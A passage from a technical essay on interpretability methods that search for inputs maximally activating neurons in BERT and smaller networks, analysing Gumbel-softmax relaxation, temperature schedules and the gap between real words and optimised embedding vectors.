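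Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem by itself. If A and B have equal scores, dividing both by the same temperature leaves them equal, so the mixture stays half and half at any temperature. This may have affected *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020), which adapted feature visualisation to BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler describe their method as the Gumbel-softmax trick, but their printed formula only divides by a temperature and applies a softmax, with no noise term.

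### Why noise helps

If A and B are equally likely, Gumbel noise breaks the tie. At a low temperature, nearly every draw is close to pure A or pure B, and both score zero. Lowering the temperature therefore lowers the average activation over many draws.

| Temperature | Average activation, A and B equally likely | Activation, C certain |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
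| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

At a temperature of 1 or below, the search therefore gets a higher average activation by putting all the probability on C than by splitting it between A and B. As the temperature approaches zero, the average activation approaches 0.72 times the probability of C. When the three tokens are equally likely, the gradient of this average is −0.08 for the scores of A and B and +0.16 for the score of C, so the search now moves towards C, the best real token.

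The argument extends to texts of any length, as long as each position draws its token independently of the others. If we fix the probabilities at every position but one, the average activation is a weighted average over the tokens that could fill the remaining position, so it is linear in that position's probabilities. As with a single word, giving all the probability to the best token never lowers the average. Doing this at each position in turn produces a single real text whose activation is at least as high as the original distribution's average. The best real text therefore scores at least as high as any distribution, though a soft input can score higher.

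This doesn't mean that the search will find the best text. The average is linear in each position separately, but not in all of them together. Imagine a unit with an activation of 2 on "ice cream", 1 on "hot dog" and 0 on "ice dog" and "hot cream". If "ice" and "cream" both start with a probability of 0.3, the average activation is

2 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67

Raising the probability of "ice" alone lowers this average, because the second word is usually "dog". Raising the probability of "cream" alone also lowers it, because the first word is usually "hot". Gradient ascent therefore ends at "hot dog", where no change to a single word raises the average.

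Noise also makes the search try different tokens, but a search can't rely on chance when the vocabulary is large. Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, ran searches of up to 2,048 steps with eight draws per step. If all of BERT's tokens stayed equally likely, a given token would be drawn at a given position about once in every two searches of that length. The search therefore needs the gradient for information about tokens that were not drawn. REINFORCE lacks this information, and it did very poorly in their experiments.

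### The search, step by step

With these pieces in place, the whole search is short.

1. Choose the length of the text and set up a table of scores, with one row for each position and one column for each token. For five positions in BERT, this is 152,610 scores.
2. Draw a fresh Gumbel noise value for every entry in the table.
3. Add the noise to the scores, divide by the temperature and apply a softmax to each row. Multiply the result by the embedding matrix to get the soft input.
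4. Run the language model on the soft input, with all its weights frozen, and record the unit's activation.
5. Backpropagate, which means to compute the gradient of the activation layer by layer from the unit back to the scores. Change the scores a little in the direction that raises the activation.
6. Lower the temperature slightly and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.
7. Read off the token with the highest score in each row.
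8. Run the model on these real tokens and record the unit's activation again.

Denamganaï and Subr start the search with random scores, while Skapars and colleagues set every score to zero, which makes the first input an average of the whole vocabulary. Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron, reasoning that the search should be able to improve on it by changing the words. Starting from an existing sentence requires giving its tokens high scores. If all other scores are zero, a token needs a score of about 12.5 to have a 90% chance of being chosen from BERT's vocabulary at its position. A score of 5 would give it a chance of one in 200.

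Some positions may have to stay fixed. BERT's input normally starts with one marker token and ends with another. Bäuerle and Wexler kept these markers fixed, as did Baeumel and colleagues. When Bäuerle and Wexler let their search change the markers too, it failed completely.

Step 8 is essential because the activation in step 4 is measured on a mixture of tokens. Bäuerle and Wexler tracked the activations of both the mixture and the real tokens during a run, and the two came closer together as the temperature fell. Skapars and colleagues check the real tokens at every step and stop as soon as they reproduce the target output. A search for high activations can't stop this way because the maximum is unknown, but the same check would let it keep the best real text it finds instead of the last. The check requires one extra run of the model per step, without a gradient.

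### Lowering the temperature

Poerner and colleagues lower the temperature slowly so that the mixture can begin smooth and end up concentrated on one word, without the instability of hard choices from the start. The schedule that Jang and colleagues used when training their image networks was

t = max(0.5, exp(−rk))

where k is the number of training steps so far and r is either 0.0001 or 0.00001. Even with the faster rate, the temperature takes about 6,900 steps to reach 0.5. In a text search of 2,048 steps, it would only fall from 1 to 0.81, so a search needs a much steeper schedule.

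A warm start brings back the problem of the mixture that does better than any single word. At a temperature of 10, draws from the vocabulary of A, B and C all lie close to an even mixture, where C has the lowest gradient, so its score falls. If the warm phase leaves C with a probability of 0.001, C wins only one draw in a thousand once the temperature is low. The exact gradient for its score is then about 0.0007, more than 200 times smaller than at equal probabilities. So the search effectively discards C before it reaches the temperatures at which C would win. Bäuerle and Wexler saw this happen in BERT. The token that most activated one neuron at a given position was "hands", but its weight in the mixture was so low that the search could not return to it.

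Starting cold avoids this, but the gradient is then very noisy. Denamganaï and Subr let the search choose its own temperatures. Each position has an additional number φ, which the search adjusts along with the scores, and its temperature is

t = ε + t₀(1 + tanh φ)

ε is a small positive number that keeps the temperature above zero. Since tanh φ lies between −1 and 1, the temperature can vary between ε and just over twice t₀.

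They tested this on finding a prompt that makes a language model produce a given text of 20 tokens, using two models with 135 million and 3 billion parameters. With a fixed temperature, the Gumbel-softmax search did barely better than REINFORCE. With a learned temperature for each position, it did far better, and with prompts of 80 tokens and 2,048 steps it reproduced the target texts perfectly or almost perfectly. It also beat the noise-free method of Skapars and colleagues, but the two methods differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The results do suggest that a poorly chosen temperature can remove most of the trick's benefit.

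They found that both the bias and the variance of the gradient were lower at a fixed temperature of 100 than at a temperature of 1, which contradicts the usual trade-off between the two. This may be partly because the derivative of the softmax contains the factor 1/t, so a high temperature shrinks the whole gradient, including its errors.

Learning the temperature could also harm a search for high activations. When A and B are equally likely, the average activation rises with the temperature, from 0.10 at t = 0.1 to 0.67 at t = 1. A search that adjusts the temperature to increase the activation would therefore raise the temperature and settle on a mixture that no real token can match. A fixed schedule lowers the temperature regardless of the effect on the activation.

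### Keeping the text readable

None of the eight steps favours ordinary language. For the larger of their two models, Denamganaï and Subr list 25 prompts of ten tokens each, all with a cross-entropy above 14. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. A model that gave equal chances to 100,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of 11.5 on any text, so the larger model predicted these prompts worse than random guessing would have.

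A fluency penalty can discourage such text. It enters at step 4, where the search now maximises

activation − λ × cross-entropy

and λ sets how much fluency matters. For a mixture, one can compute the surprise of every token at each position and weight it by the token's share, so the penalty has a gradient too. If the model under study predicts the next token, a single run gives both the activation and the cross-entropy. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so it needs a second model to supply the penalty, and this model has to share BERT's vocabulary because the weights of the mixture refer to BERT's tokens.

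Poerner and colleagues used no fluency penalty, while Thompson and colleagues optimised activation and fluency together. Skapars and colleagues tested their search with and without a penalty. With it, exact recovery rose from 95.7% to 98.1% for children's stories like those in the model's training data and from 87.6% to 88.7% for Reddit comments, but fell from 79.5% to 75.3% for random tokens. A penalty thus helps slightly when the text to be found is ordinary. But a unit may respond most strongly to a misspelling or an odd combination of words, and a penalty would steer the search away from such text.

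### When the model receives a mixture

Gu, Im and Li (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding*, found that mixtures of embeddings cause errors in a trained model. They were training a network to write translations that a translation model would score highly. The network uses each word it produces as the input for the next, and the Gumbel-softmax relaxation turns that input into a mixture of embeddings. The resulting inaccuracy, which they call a mixing error, accumulates as the network carries its internal state forward, so later words get worse even at a small temperature.

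In an input search, every position holds a mixture of tokens at the same time, and a recurrent network like the one Poerner and colleagues studied carries errors from early positions to later ones. The search does not feed the model's output back into its input, though, which removes one way for errors to accumulate.

Recent language models seem to largely ignore all but the biggest component of a mixture. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, fed mixtures of plausible next tokens to models with 32 billion parameters. Across nearly a million steps of one model's reasoning, its prediction after a mixture was usually almost identical to its prediction after the top token alone. They also built mixtures of 60% of one token and 40% of another with a different meaning, and translated the model's intermediate states into the tokens they most resembled. Traces of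 both tokens grew over the first two or three layers, but in later layers the 60% token dominated and the other faded.

*The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports a similar collapse. Replacing a mixture with its top token barely changed the internal states of the two models tested, with average cosine similarities of 0.996 and 0.998. But the mixtures already had nearly all their weight on one token. The entropy of the weights, which measures how spread out they are, averaged 0.18 for one model and 0.10 for the other, about the same as for two tokens weighted 95/5 and 98/2. The 60/40 mixtures of Wu and colleagues have an entropy of 0.67, which makes them a much harder test.

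A mixture with one clearly dominant token may therefore behave much like that token for a unit in a late layer, but not for one in the first few layers. Even for late layers, these results are limited evidence about a search, because both groups used mixtures that came from the model's own predictions. A search looks for whichever mixture activates the unit most, so it will tend to find mixtures that don't behave like their dominant token. Also, if the model suppresses the smaller components, changing their shares has little effect on the activation, so the gradient probably carries little information about tokens that aren't yet dominant.

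Gu and colleagues addressed this problem with the straight-through estimator, which they found helped despite its bias. In the search above, it changes only the input that step 3 passes to the model. Every run in step 4 then measures a real text, and the search can keep the best one.

But the search can still move towards the wrong tokens. For A, B and C, the plain straight-through estimator at a temperature of 1 has the same average gradient as the softmax search, because the slope of this unit's activation is linear in the embedding. The search would therefore tend to discard C and alternate between A and B, which both give an activation of zero.

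## What did the search find in a small network, and why did it fail on BERT?

Poerner and colleagues tested the search on Imaginet, a small network for image captions, which they rebuilt from a 2017 design by Kádár and colleagues. Imaginet has two recurrent networks with 1,024 hidden neurons each, which process a caption one word at a time and share an embedding matrix. The language network predicts the next word of the caption, and the visual network predicts a list of numbers that describe the photograph. Both learned from 566,435 captions in MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes.

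### The test on Imaginet

Most of the test concerned the projection layer, which turns the hidden neurons' activations into predictions. In the language network, each projection neuron's activation is the score of one word as a candidate for the next word, so the neuron's role is known in advance. The "umbrella" neuron, for example, should be highly active after text that "umbrella" is likely to follow. Poerner and colleagues picked 160 projection neurons at random and searched, for each one, for a five-word phrase that activated it as strongly as possible. For comparison, they took the five-word phrase that activated each neuron most from a large corpus of similar text.

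The search needed a different target for hidden neurons. Their activations pass through a function that levels off at 1, and many phrases bring a single neuron close to that limit, so testing on single neurons would hardly separate good methods from bad ones. Poerner and colleagues therefore grouped hidden neurons whose activations rose and fell together on corpus phrases, and looked for phrases that gave a whole group a high average activation.

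They compared the two phrases for each neuron or group with a paired t-test, which divides the average gain by its standard error:

t = average gain / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gains and n is the number of neurons or groups. The Gumbel-softmax search beat the corpus in all four tests, with t values so large that chance would practically never produce them. For projection neurons, t was 23.5 in the visual network and 33.6 in the language network. For groups of hidden neurons, it was 14.1 and 21.7.

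The values also show how consistent the gains were. If each network supplied 160 projection neurons, the average gain in the visual network was 23.5/√160, or about 1.9 standard deviations. If the gains followed a bell curve, the corpus phrase would then have been better for only about 3% of the neurons. (If the two networks supplied 160 between them, the gains were more consistent still.)

A t-test provides little information about the size of a gain, but the published examples give some idea of it. The visual neurons have no names, so the labels used here only describe the phrases.

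| Neuron | Best corpus phrase | Activation | Phrase from the search | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, food | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Visual, aircraft | fighter jet flying in formation | 31.25 | propelleor phrases jetliners treetops flight | 37.82 |
| Visual, ball games | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 |
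| Language, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| Language, "windshield" | the view through a car | 10.42 | logging jeep watch through cracked | 14.87 |
| Language, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |
| Language, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |

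The gains in the table range from 16% to 43%. The misspellings, such as "sandwhich" and "propelleor", come from Imaginet's vocabulary. Most of the phrases have an obvious topic, but a few words don't fit, such as "fangs" among the foods and "phrases" among the aircraft. Nearly all of these words are in the first or second position. A recurrent network updates the same hidden state at every word, so later words partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones. An early word therefore probably made little difference to the activation, and replacing a poor one would have gained little.

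The corpus phrases may be easy to beat. Caption writers put "a" and "and" between the names of foods, and replacing those words in "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" with more foods would probably raise the activation too. A comparison with corpus phrases improved by trial and error, one word at a time, would have shown how much the gradient contributed. Still, the three gradient methods without noise did not beat even the original corpus phrases.

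### Function words

The corpus phrases for the visual neurons are full of function words, such as "a", "and" and "under", which do more for a sentence's grammar than for its topic. The search could have used these words too but rarely did. Poerner and colleagues concluded that the visual network seems to ignore them.

The evidence doesn't quite support this, because a word can affect a neuron without appearing in the best phrase. Suppose a food neuron's activation rises by 12 for every food word and by 5 for an "and" between two foods. Five food words give 60, while four food words and an "and" give 53, so the best five-word phrase leaves out "and" even though it raises the activation in every caption that lists foods. Words that lower the activation would be missing from the best phrase too. A direct test would be to delete the function words from ordinary captions and measure how much the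 activations change.

In the language network, the search sometimes put function words directly before the word the neuron predicts. It found "under an" for "umbrella" and "stares to their" for "left". This is better evidence, because the search could have put any word in those positions. Poerner and colleagues concluded that the network had learned some syntax, as Kádár and colleagues had suggested.

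It is unclear how much syntax the next-word network learned, since a network that had learned only which words usually come just before "umbrella" would also favour "under an". The phrases are grammatical only in their last two or three words, and even there, "through cracked" lacks the article that "windshield" would need. The contrast between the two networks still makes sense, because predicting the next word requires some knowledge of word order, while a list of the objects in a caption already gives a good deal of information about the photograph.

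### The "race" neuron

For the "race" neuron, the best corpus phrase mentions only a horse, while the phrase from the Gumbel-softmax search mentions both horses and motorbikes. Poerner and colleagues give this as an example of a topic that a corpus search can miss.

Reading more than the top result of the corpus search might have revealed both topics, since captions about motorbike races may have been a little further down the list.

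One phrase also doesn't prove that all its words matter, since the misfits in the table show that words can stay in a phrase without contributing much. Replacing "motocycles" with an unrelated word and measuring the activation again would show whether it contributes. It probably does, because the neuron predicts the word "race" and people race motorbikes. But that argument relies on knowing what the neuron does, which researchers usually don't know about the units they study.

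The shorter workshop version of Poerner and colleagues' paper leaves out the "race" neuron, the hidden neurons and the t-tests.

### Unpredictable results on BERT

Graham and colleagues describe the Gumbel-softmax search as a partial success on smaller language models. BERT is a much harder target than Imaginet because a neuron in BERT can have up to twelve layers below it, each mixing information from every position in the text. Imaginet has only one recurrent layer and a projection between the embeddings and the neuron.

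Bäuerle and Wexler presented their experiments on BERT at a 2020 workshop on visualisation and AI. In one run they show in detail, the activation rose 31%, from 0.0436 for the starting corpus sentence to 0.0570. This gain was similar to those on Imaginet, but the sentence soon turned into gibberish.

The search found highly activating sentences for some neurons but not others. Bäuerle and Wexler could not consistently recover even the activation they had started with. The search did better when it could change only one word, but it still sometimes failed.

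A search can start from one of the best sentences known and still end with a worse one, partly because a high temperature largely removes the starting sentence from the input. Suppose each token of that sentence has a score that gives it 90% of the mixture at its position when the temperature is 1, and every other token in BERT's vocabulary has a score of zero. The original token's share falls to 1.7% at a temperature of 2 and to about 0.01% at 10. Bäuerle and Wexler started with broad mixtures and gradually narrowed them, so the first gradients may have come from inputs that contained almost nothing of the original sentence. By the time the temperature was low, the scores had changed.

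Bäuerle and Wexler were surprised by the failure, because the method had worked for Poerner and colleagues, and they pointed out that BERT is far more complex than the networks studied before. But they may also have used a different method. Their formula as printed has no noise, and a softmax search without noise had failed on Imaginet too. If they ran the formula as printed, the missing noise could explain the failure just as well as BERT's complexity could.

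Their code may have included noise. They say that none of their experiments was completely reproducible, and a search without noise should give the same result every time it starts from the same sentence. But the randomness could also have come from another source.

### Did annealing discard the best word?

Bäuerle and Wexler offered two explanations and looked for evidence of each in searches that changed a single word. The first was that annealing, the gradual lowering of the temperature, removes from the mixture tokens that would strongly activate the neuron on their own.

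Bäuerle and Wexler tracked the weights of the mixture during the search that failed to find "hands". As the temperature fell, the search ruled out more and more tokens until only "pile", "gas" and "gles" were left, three word pieces that BERT uses to continue a word. None of them activated the neuron strongly. Bäuerle and Wexler then put every token in the vocabulary into the same position and recorded the activation. "Hands" activated the neuron most, and none of the tokens with a high weight in the mixture was among those with the highest activations.

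Trying every token showed that the search missed the best one, but it is less certain that annealing was the cause. "Hands" could have lost out as token C did in the earlier toy example, in which case adding noise would have helped but lowering the temperature more slowly would not. Or the gradient may have been misleading for reasons unrelated to temperature. Rerunning the search with noise, and again at a constant low temperature, would help distinguish these possibilities.

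The schedule does matter in at least one other setting. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a network that learns to write and run programs made of discrete symbols, which it chooses with a Gumbel-softmax. Lowering the temperature too quickly made the results much worse, while a gradual schedule worked reliably. Removing the noisy sampling from the part that runs the programs reduced accuracy on new combinations of operations from 97% to 5%, and removing it from the part that writes them reduced accuracy to 76%. But this network trained with the relaxation in place, so its weights could adapt to mixtures, whereas BERT's weights were frozen and had never adapted to them.

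### A neuron that responds to "for"

The second explanation was that some neurons are too specialised for gradient ascent. Bäuerle and Wexler took a neuron that responds strongly to "for" and measured its activation on the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that of "for". None activated it nearly as much as "for" did, and none would have made the top thirty tokens for that position. They suggested that a search would struggle to find such an isolated peak.

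This is plausible, but inactive neighbours alone don't make a token hard to find. For example, three tokens could have the embeddings *for* = (10, 1), *of* = (10, 0) and *cat* = (0, 0), and a unit's activation could be the second number. *Of* is about ten times closer to *for* than *cat* is, but both have an activation of 0. The gradient with respect to the three mixture weights is 1 for *for* and 0 for the other two, whatever the current mixture, so the search would go straight to *for*.

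Whether the search can find "for" depends on how the activation changes as the share of "for" in the mixture grows. If the activation rises steadily, the gradient points toward "for" from the start, but if it stays flat until "for" makes up 95% of the mixture, the gradient can't guide the search until it has almost reached "for". Bäuerle and Wexler could have measured this with a few dozen runs of BERT, by raising the share of "for" in small steps and recording the activation at each one.

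Later work on a different model suggests that the gradient is often a poor guide even without annealing. Cardoso and colleagues studied a search that always gives the model real tokens and uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. For sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, they drew replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. Within this shortlist, a token's rank was a weak predictor of whether it would raise the activation, although the highest-ranked tokens produced a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The search used no mixtures or temperature, so neither can explain why rank predicted so little.

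Cardoso and colleagues also compare searching for latents that respond to a single token to looking for a needle in a haystack, which fits the "for" neuron well. Their results make the second explanation more believable for language models in general, but can't show that it caused any particular failure on BERT.

### How much two examples can prove

The "hands" example shows that a search can miss the best token even when it has only one word to choose. The "for" example shows that a neuron in BERT can respond to a token but hardly at all to its nearest neighbours. Both claims are about what can happen, so one well-checked case is enough to prove each.

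Bäuerle and Wexler do not report a success rate or how many neurons they tested, so their evidence cannot show how often either problem occurs or which causes more failures. They describe the loss of "hands" cautiously, as one possible problem with the method. Poerner and colleagues, by contrast, chose their neurons at random and tested all of them in the same way, which allows a general claim about Imaginet.

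When Cardoso and colleagues repeated their search from the same starting text, the final activations also varied, typically over a range equal to 20% of the highest activation in the corpus. If searches on BERT vary as much, a single run that gains 31%, or falls short by a similar amount, is weak evidence about the neuron.

A larger test would have taken little compute. One run of BERT gives the activations of all its neurons, so running it on the same sentence 30,522 times, with a different token at one position each time, would identify the best token at that position for every neuron. Researchers could then run the search on a random sample of neurons, with and without noise, and count how often each version finds the best token.

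The search did comparatively well on BERT when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to reproduce the activations of a whole layer instead of maximising one neuron. They took this as a sign that the approach had no major conceptual flaw.

### Explaining image classifiers with words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Gumbel-softmax trick to search for words that excite a neuron or class of an image classifier. In this method, BERT writes the text and is not the model being explained.

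The search begins with a template such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...", and BERT fills in the blanks. The search adjusts only a vector of 768 numbers, placed before the template, that influences which words BERT picks. At each blank, a Gumbel-softmax with a constant temperature of 1 samples one word from BERT's vocabulary. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, makes a picture from the completed sentence, and the classifier processes it. The gradient of the classifier's activation then passes back through the image generator and BERT to the vector.

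The gradient was often too small to be useful after passing through all these models, so Carnemolla and colleagues added a second objective. For each blank, the program records the classifier's average response to each word BERT has chosen. It then trains the vector to make BERT predict the word with the best average response. This gives the vector a much more direct signal, based on real words that have already worked.

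Carnemolla and colleagues tested prompts for 30 classes, with and without the second objective, by generating 100 images for each and measuring how reliably the images activated the class. The second objective raised the average score from 11.8 to 75.4 when the prompt had several blanks, and from 23.7 to 43.9 when it had one. Without the second objective, searching for several words at once did worse than searching for one, as Bäuerle and Wexler had also found. Much of DEXTER's success seems to come from keeping track of which words worked, and the relaxed gradient achieved little on its own.

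The simplest alternative, asking the image generator for the class by name, scored 64.7. For 15 of the classes, human annotators had judged that the classifier's most important features belong to the object itself. DEXTER had almost no advantage on these, scoring 87.9 against 86.4. On the other 15, where the classifier relies on things that tend to accompany the object, DEXTER scored 63.0 and the class name 43.1. For "dog sled", for example, none of the classifier's five most important features shows a sled, so a prompt that names only the sled can miss what the classifier responds to.

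A method that finds hidden cues would ideally produce this pattern, but the scores vary widely between classes. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the 20-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Comparing the scores class by class might give a clearer answer.

Stronger evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset with a known flaw. Most of its pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and most of its pictures of landbirds have land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. DEXTER's words for both classes described backgrounds rather than birds: "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the training pictures by background, then trained a new classifier to do well on every group. The words had evidently identified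 the real problem, because the new classifier's accuracy on the hardest group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the same training method used the correct group labels.

DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class. The words it finds are easier to interpret than those from a search on BERT's neurons, because BERT tends to fill blanks with plausible words and Stable Diffusion tends to draw recognisable scenes. These tendencies also restrict the search, so DEXTER would miss a pattern that activates the classifier if Stable Diffusion can't draw it from a short sentence.

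### Searching for labels and choosing features

One can also search directly for a word that describes a unit, rather than for text that activates it. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) gives every token a score and uses a softmax to turn the scores into a mixture of tokens. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, receives this mixture as a feature's label and predicts which tokens in a text activate the feature. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to make the predictions more accurate. The search found suitable one-word labels for simple features such as animals and numbers. However, the activations were synthetic, with each token marked active or inactive, so the experiment shows that the search can recover a label when a good one exists. Many units in a real model may have no one-word description.

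The Gumbel-softmax trick can also be used to build a model that is easier to explain. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) uses it for gates that control which features a model may use for a prediction, so the list of open gates can serve as part of the explanation. Each gate has only two options, compared with 30,522 at every position in BERT's input. The gates are also present during training, which lets the rest of the model adapt to them.

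## How much of a neuron's range can real words reach?

Trying every word found "hands", a better word that the search on BERT had missed. This was a search failure, which a better search could fix. But a neuron may also respond most strongly to a vector that is not the embedding of any word. Even the best word may then activate it only weakly, a vocabulary limit that no search over words can overcome.

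### Tokens, mixtures and arbitrary vectors

To separate the two problems, one can compare the highest activation over three sets of inputs. The smallest set contains only the embeddings of real tokens. The next contains every mixture of them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe this set as the convex hull of the embeddings. The largest contains every possible vector of 768 numbers, or however many the model uses. Each set includes the one before it, so

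best token ≤ best mixture ≤ best vector

where each term stands for the highest activation in that set.

In the earlier toy example, with tokens A, B and C and activation 4xy, the highest activation was 0.72 for a single token (C) and 1 for a mixture. If we allow any vector, the activation has no maximum, because doubling a vector quadruples it. If we limit vectors to length 1, the length of A and B, the highest activation is 2, at about (0.71, 0.71).

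A Gumbel-softmax search moves through mixtures of tokens but returns actual tokens, so its result can't have an activation above 0.72 here. If it returns A, which has an activation of 0, it has failed to find C. The difference between 0.72 and 2 would remain even if the search worked perfectly.

A mixture of tokens can activate a unit more strongly than the best single token only if the unit's response to the embedding is nonlinear. If the activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, a mixture's activation is a weighted average of its tokens' activations, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Arbitrary vectors can exceed the best token's activation even for a linear unit.

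### Trying every word on 924 neurons

Baeumel and colleagues measured the smallest and largest sets on BERT. They randomly picked 77 of the 768 outputs in each of the 12 layers, for a total of 924 neurons. Every input was a single word between BERT's opening and closing markers. They recorded each neuron's activation at the word's position, before the layer's final normalisation.

Baeumel and colleagues found the best word for each neuron by trying the whole vocabulary. They found the best vector by gradient ascent on the word's row of X, with no limits on its 30,522 entries. Poerner and colleagues had tried a similar search on Imaginet but turned the result back into words, whereas Baeumel and colleagues kept the vector as it was. They ran each search for 5,000 steps at a very high learning rate of 100, because searches with smaller rates did not converge.

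The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best words averaged 1.28, about 3% as much. Baeumel and colleagues tried every word, so a failed search can't explain the low figure for words. Gradient ascent may have missed the best vectors, in which case the true percentage is even lower.

The optimised vectors were on average only 1.29 times as long as the vectors for the best words, so length is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also didn't depend much on depth. Activations fell by 1.87 per layer for the optimised vectors and by 0.03 for the words. At those rates, the words reached roughly 2.7% of the optimised vectors' activation in the first layer and 3.5% in the last.

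The standard deviation of the best words' activations across neurons was 1.9, larger than their mean of 1.28, so a few neurons probably respond to some word much more strongly than average. Baeumel and colleagues did not measure the best mixture, so it is unclear how much of the gap is between tokens and mixtures.

### The nearest word is the wrong one

Baeumel and colleagues also looked for the word closest to each optimised vector. The average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit", and its similarity to about half the vocabulary is between 0.1 and 0.2.

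Most neurons' lists of nearest words had no obvious theme. For one neuron in the first layer, the three nearest words were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails". For another, in the last layer, they were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting", two of which are related. For all but about three of the 924 neurons (99.7%), the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

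This is good evidence against interpreting an optimised vector by its nearest word. Work on soft prompts, which are vectors that researchers train and place before a text to make a frozen model better at a task, also supports this. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing a soft prompt with its nearest tokens gives gibberish and loses all of the improvement. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that a soft prompt can be within 2% of the best accuracy on a task while its nearest words spell out any chosen text, even a description of a contradictory task.

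But the 99.7% result is not evidence against the best word itself, which Baeumel and colleagues found without using the optimised vector at all.

### Groups of neurons

If single neurons don't correspond to words, groups of them might. Baeumel and colleagues chose 100 target words, 80 at random and 20 by hand to include some common ones. For each word, they selected the neurons that it activated most and searched for a vector that gave the group a high average activation.

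They selected neurons either by activation or by relative activation, which is the activation divided by the neuron's activation on its best word. Dividing kept neurons with a large range from dominating. These results come from selecting by relative activation.

| Neurons in group | Target word is the nearest word | Activation, optimised vector | Activation, target word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
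| 10 | 0% | 8.94 | 1.07 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 48% | 2.40 | 0.87 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 67% | 1.48 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| 450 | 65% | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.7 |

With 250 neurons, the optimised vector for "hilltop" was closest to "hilltop", "rooftop" and "horizon". Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons, and that words may be suitable explanations for some groups of neurons.

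Baeumel and colleagues chose the groups of neurons in a circular way, as they partly acknowledge. They picked neurons because a word activated them, then searched for an input that activates those neurons, and often got the word back. They defend this as a check that the search can produce something like a word when it should. The check is reasonable, and the search did fairly well on it, since a random guess would be right once in 30,522 tries.

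Getting the word back is much weaker evidence that the neurons encode it, because the word could also be recovered from units that have learned nothing. Suppose 9,216 units each multiply the input by their own random weights and add up the results. The 250 that respond most to "hilltop" would all have weights that lean slightly towards its embedding. When we add up their weights, the shared lean accumulates and the rest mostly cancels. The vector that gives these 250 units their highest average activation would have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to "hilltop", compared with the 0.21 that Baeumel and colleagues found on average for groups of 250 in BERT. Running the same test on a copy of BERT with random weights would show how much of the 67% comes from selecting the neurons that respond most to the word.

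Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that when the search failed completely, the group did not encode the word. But if we take success as evidence that a group encodes a word and failure as evidence that it doesn't, we can't use the test to tell whether the method is wrong.

The narrowing gap in activation is also easy to misread. The target word's average activation did not rise with the size of the group. It fell from 1.07 to 0.69, while that of the optimised vector fell much further, from 8.94 to 1.16. This would happen even if the neurons had nothing to do with one another. Suppose that each of k units responds to its own direction, and that all these directions are at right angles. A vector of fixed length can't point along all of them at once, and the highest average it can reach is

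(highest activation of one unit)/√k

The formula predicts that 42.5 for a single neuron falls to 13.4 for 10 neurons and 2.0 for 450. The groups that Baeumel and colleagues chose by activation alone reached 13.3 and 1.5. Much of the improvement from a factor of 33 to a factor of 1.7 may therefore come from averaging over more neurons. The comparison word also changes, from the best word in the vocabulary for single neurons to the target word for groups.

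### Does a low share make a word a bad explanation?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are not faithful explanations of single neurons. They argue that a word can't capture what a neuron encodes if it activates the neuron to only 3% of its potential. They apply the same objection to the Gumbel-softmax search of Poerner and colleagues because it can only return words.

I think this argument confuses how far a neuron can go with what it does on text.

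The earlier example shows the difference. Its word vectors are *for* = (10, 1), *of* = (10, 0) and *cat* = (0, 0), and the second number is the activation. In any text made of these three words, the unit is active only on *for*, so "responds to *for*" is a perfect explanation. But *for* has an activation of 1, while the best vector of the same length, (0, 10.05), has an activation of 10.05. The word reaches only 10% of the unit's range, and its cosine similarity to the best vector is 0.1.

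The unused range is large because *for* and *of* have almost the same vector. A unit that distinguishes them must respond to the small difference between their vectors, and an arbitrary vector can consist of only that difference.

The optimised vectors, at 0.124, are also no closer to words than random directions, for which the earlier estimate gives a similarity of about 0.15 with BERT's vocabulary. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, a word with that similarity and the average lengths above would reach about 10% of the best vector's activation, so distance alone could produce a tenfold gap. But BERT's neurons don't compute weighted sums of the input. If they did, the nearest word would usually be the best word or close to it.

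The 3% figure is evidence against the idea that a typical neuron is a template for a word, with its highest activation at that word's embedding. If it were, the best word would reach nearly 100%.

### Are the optimised vectors adversarial?

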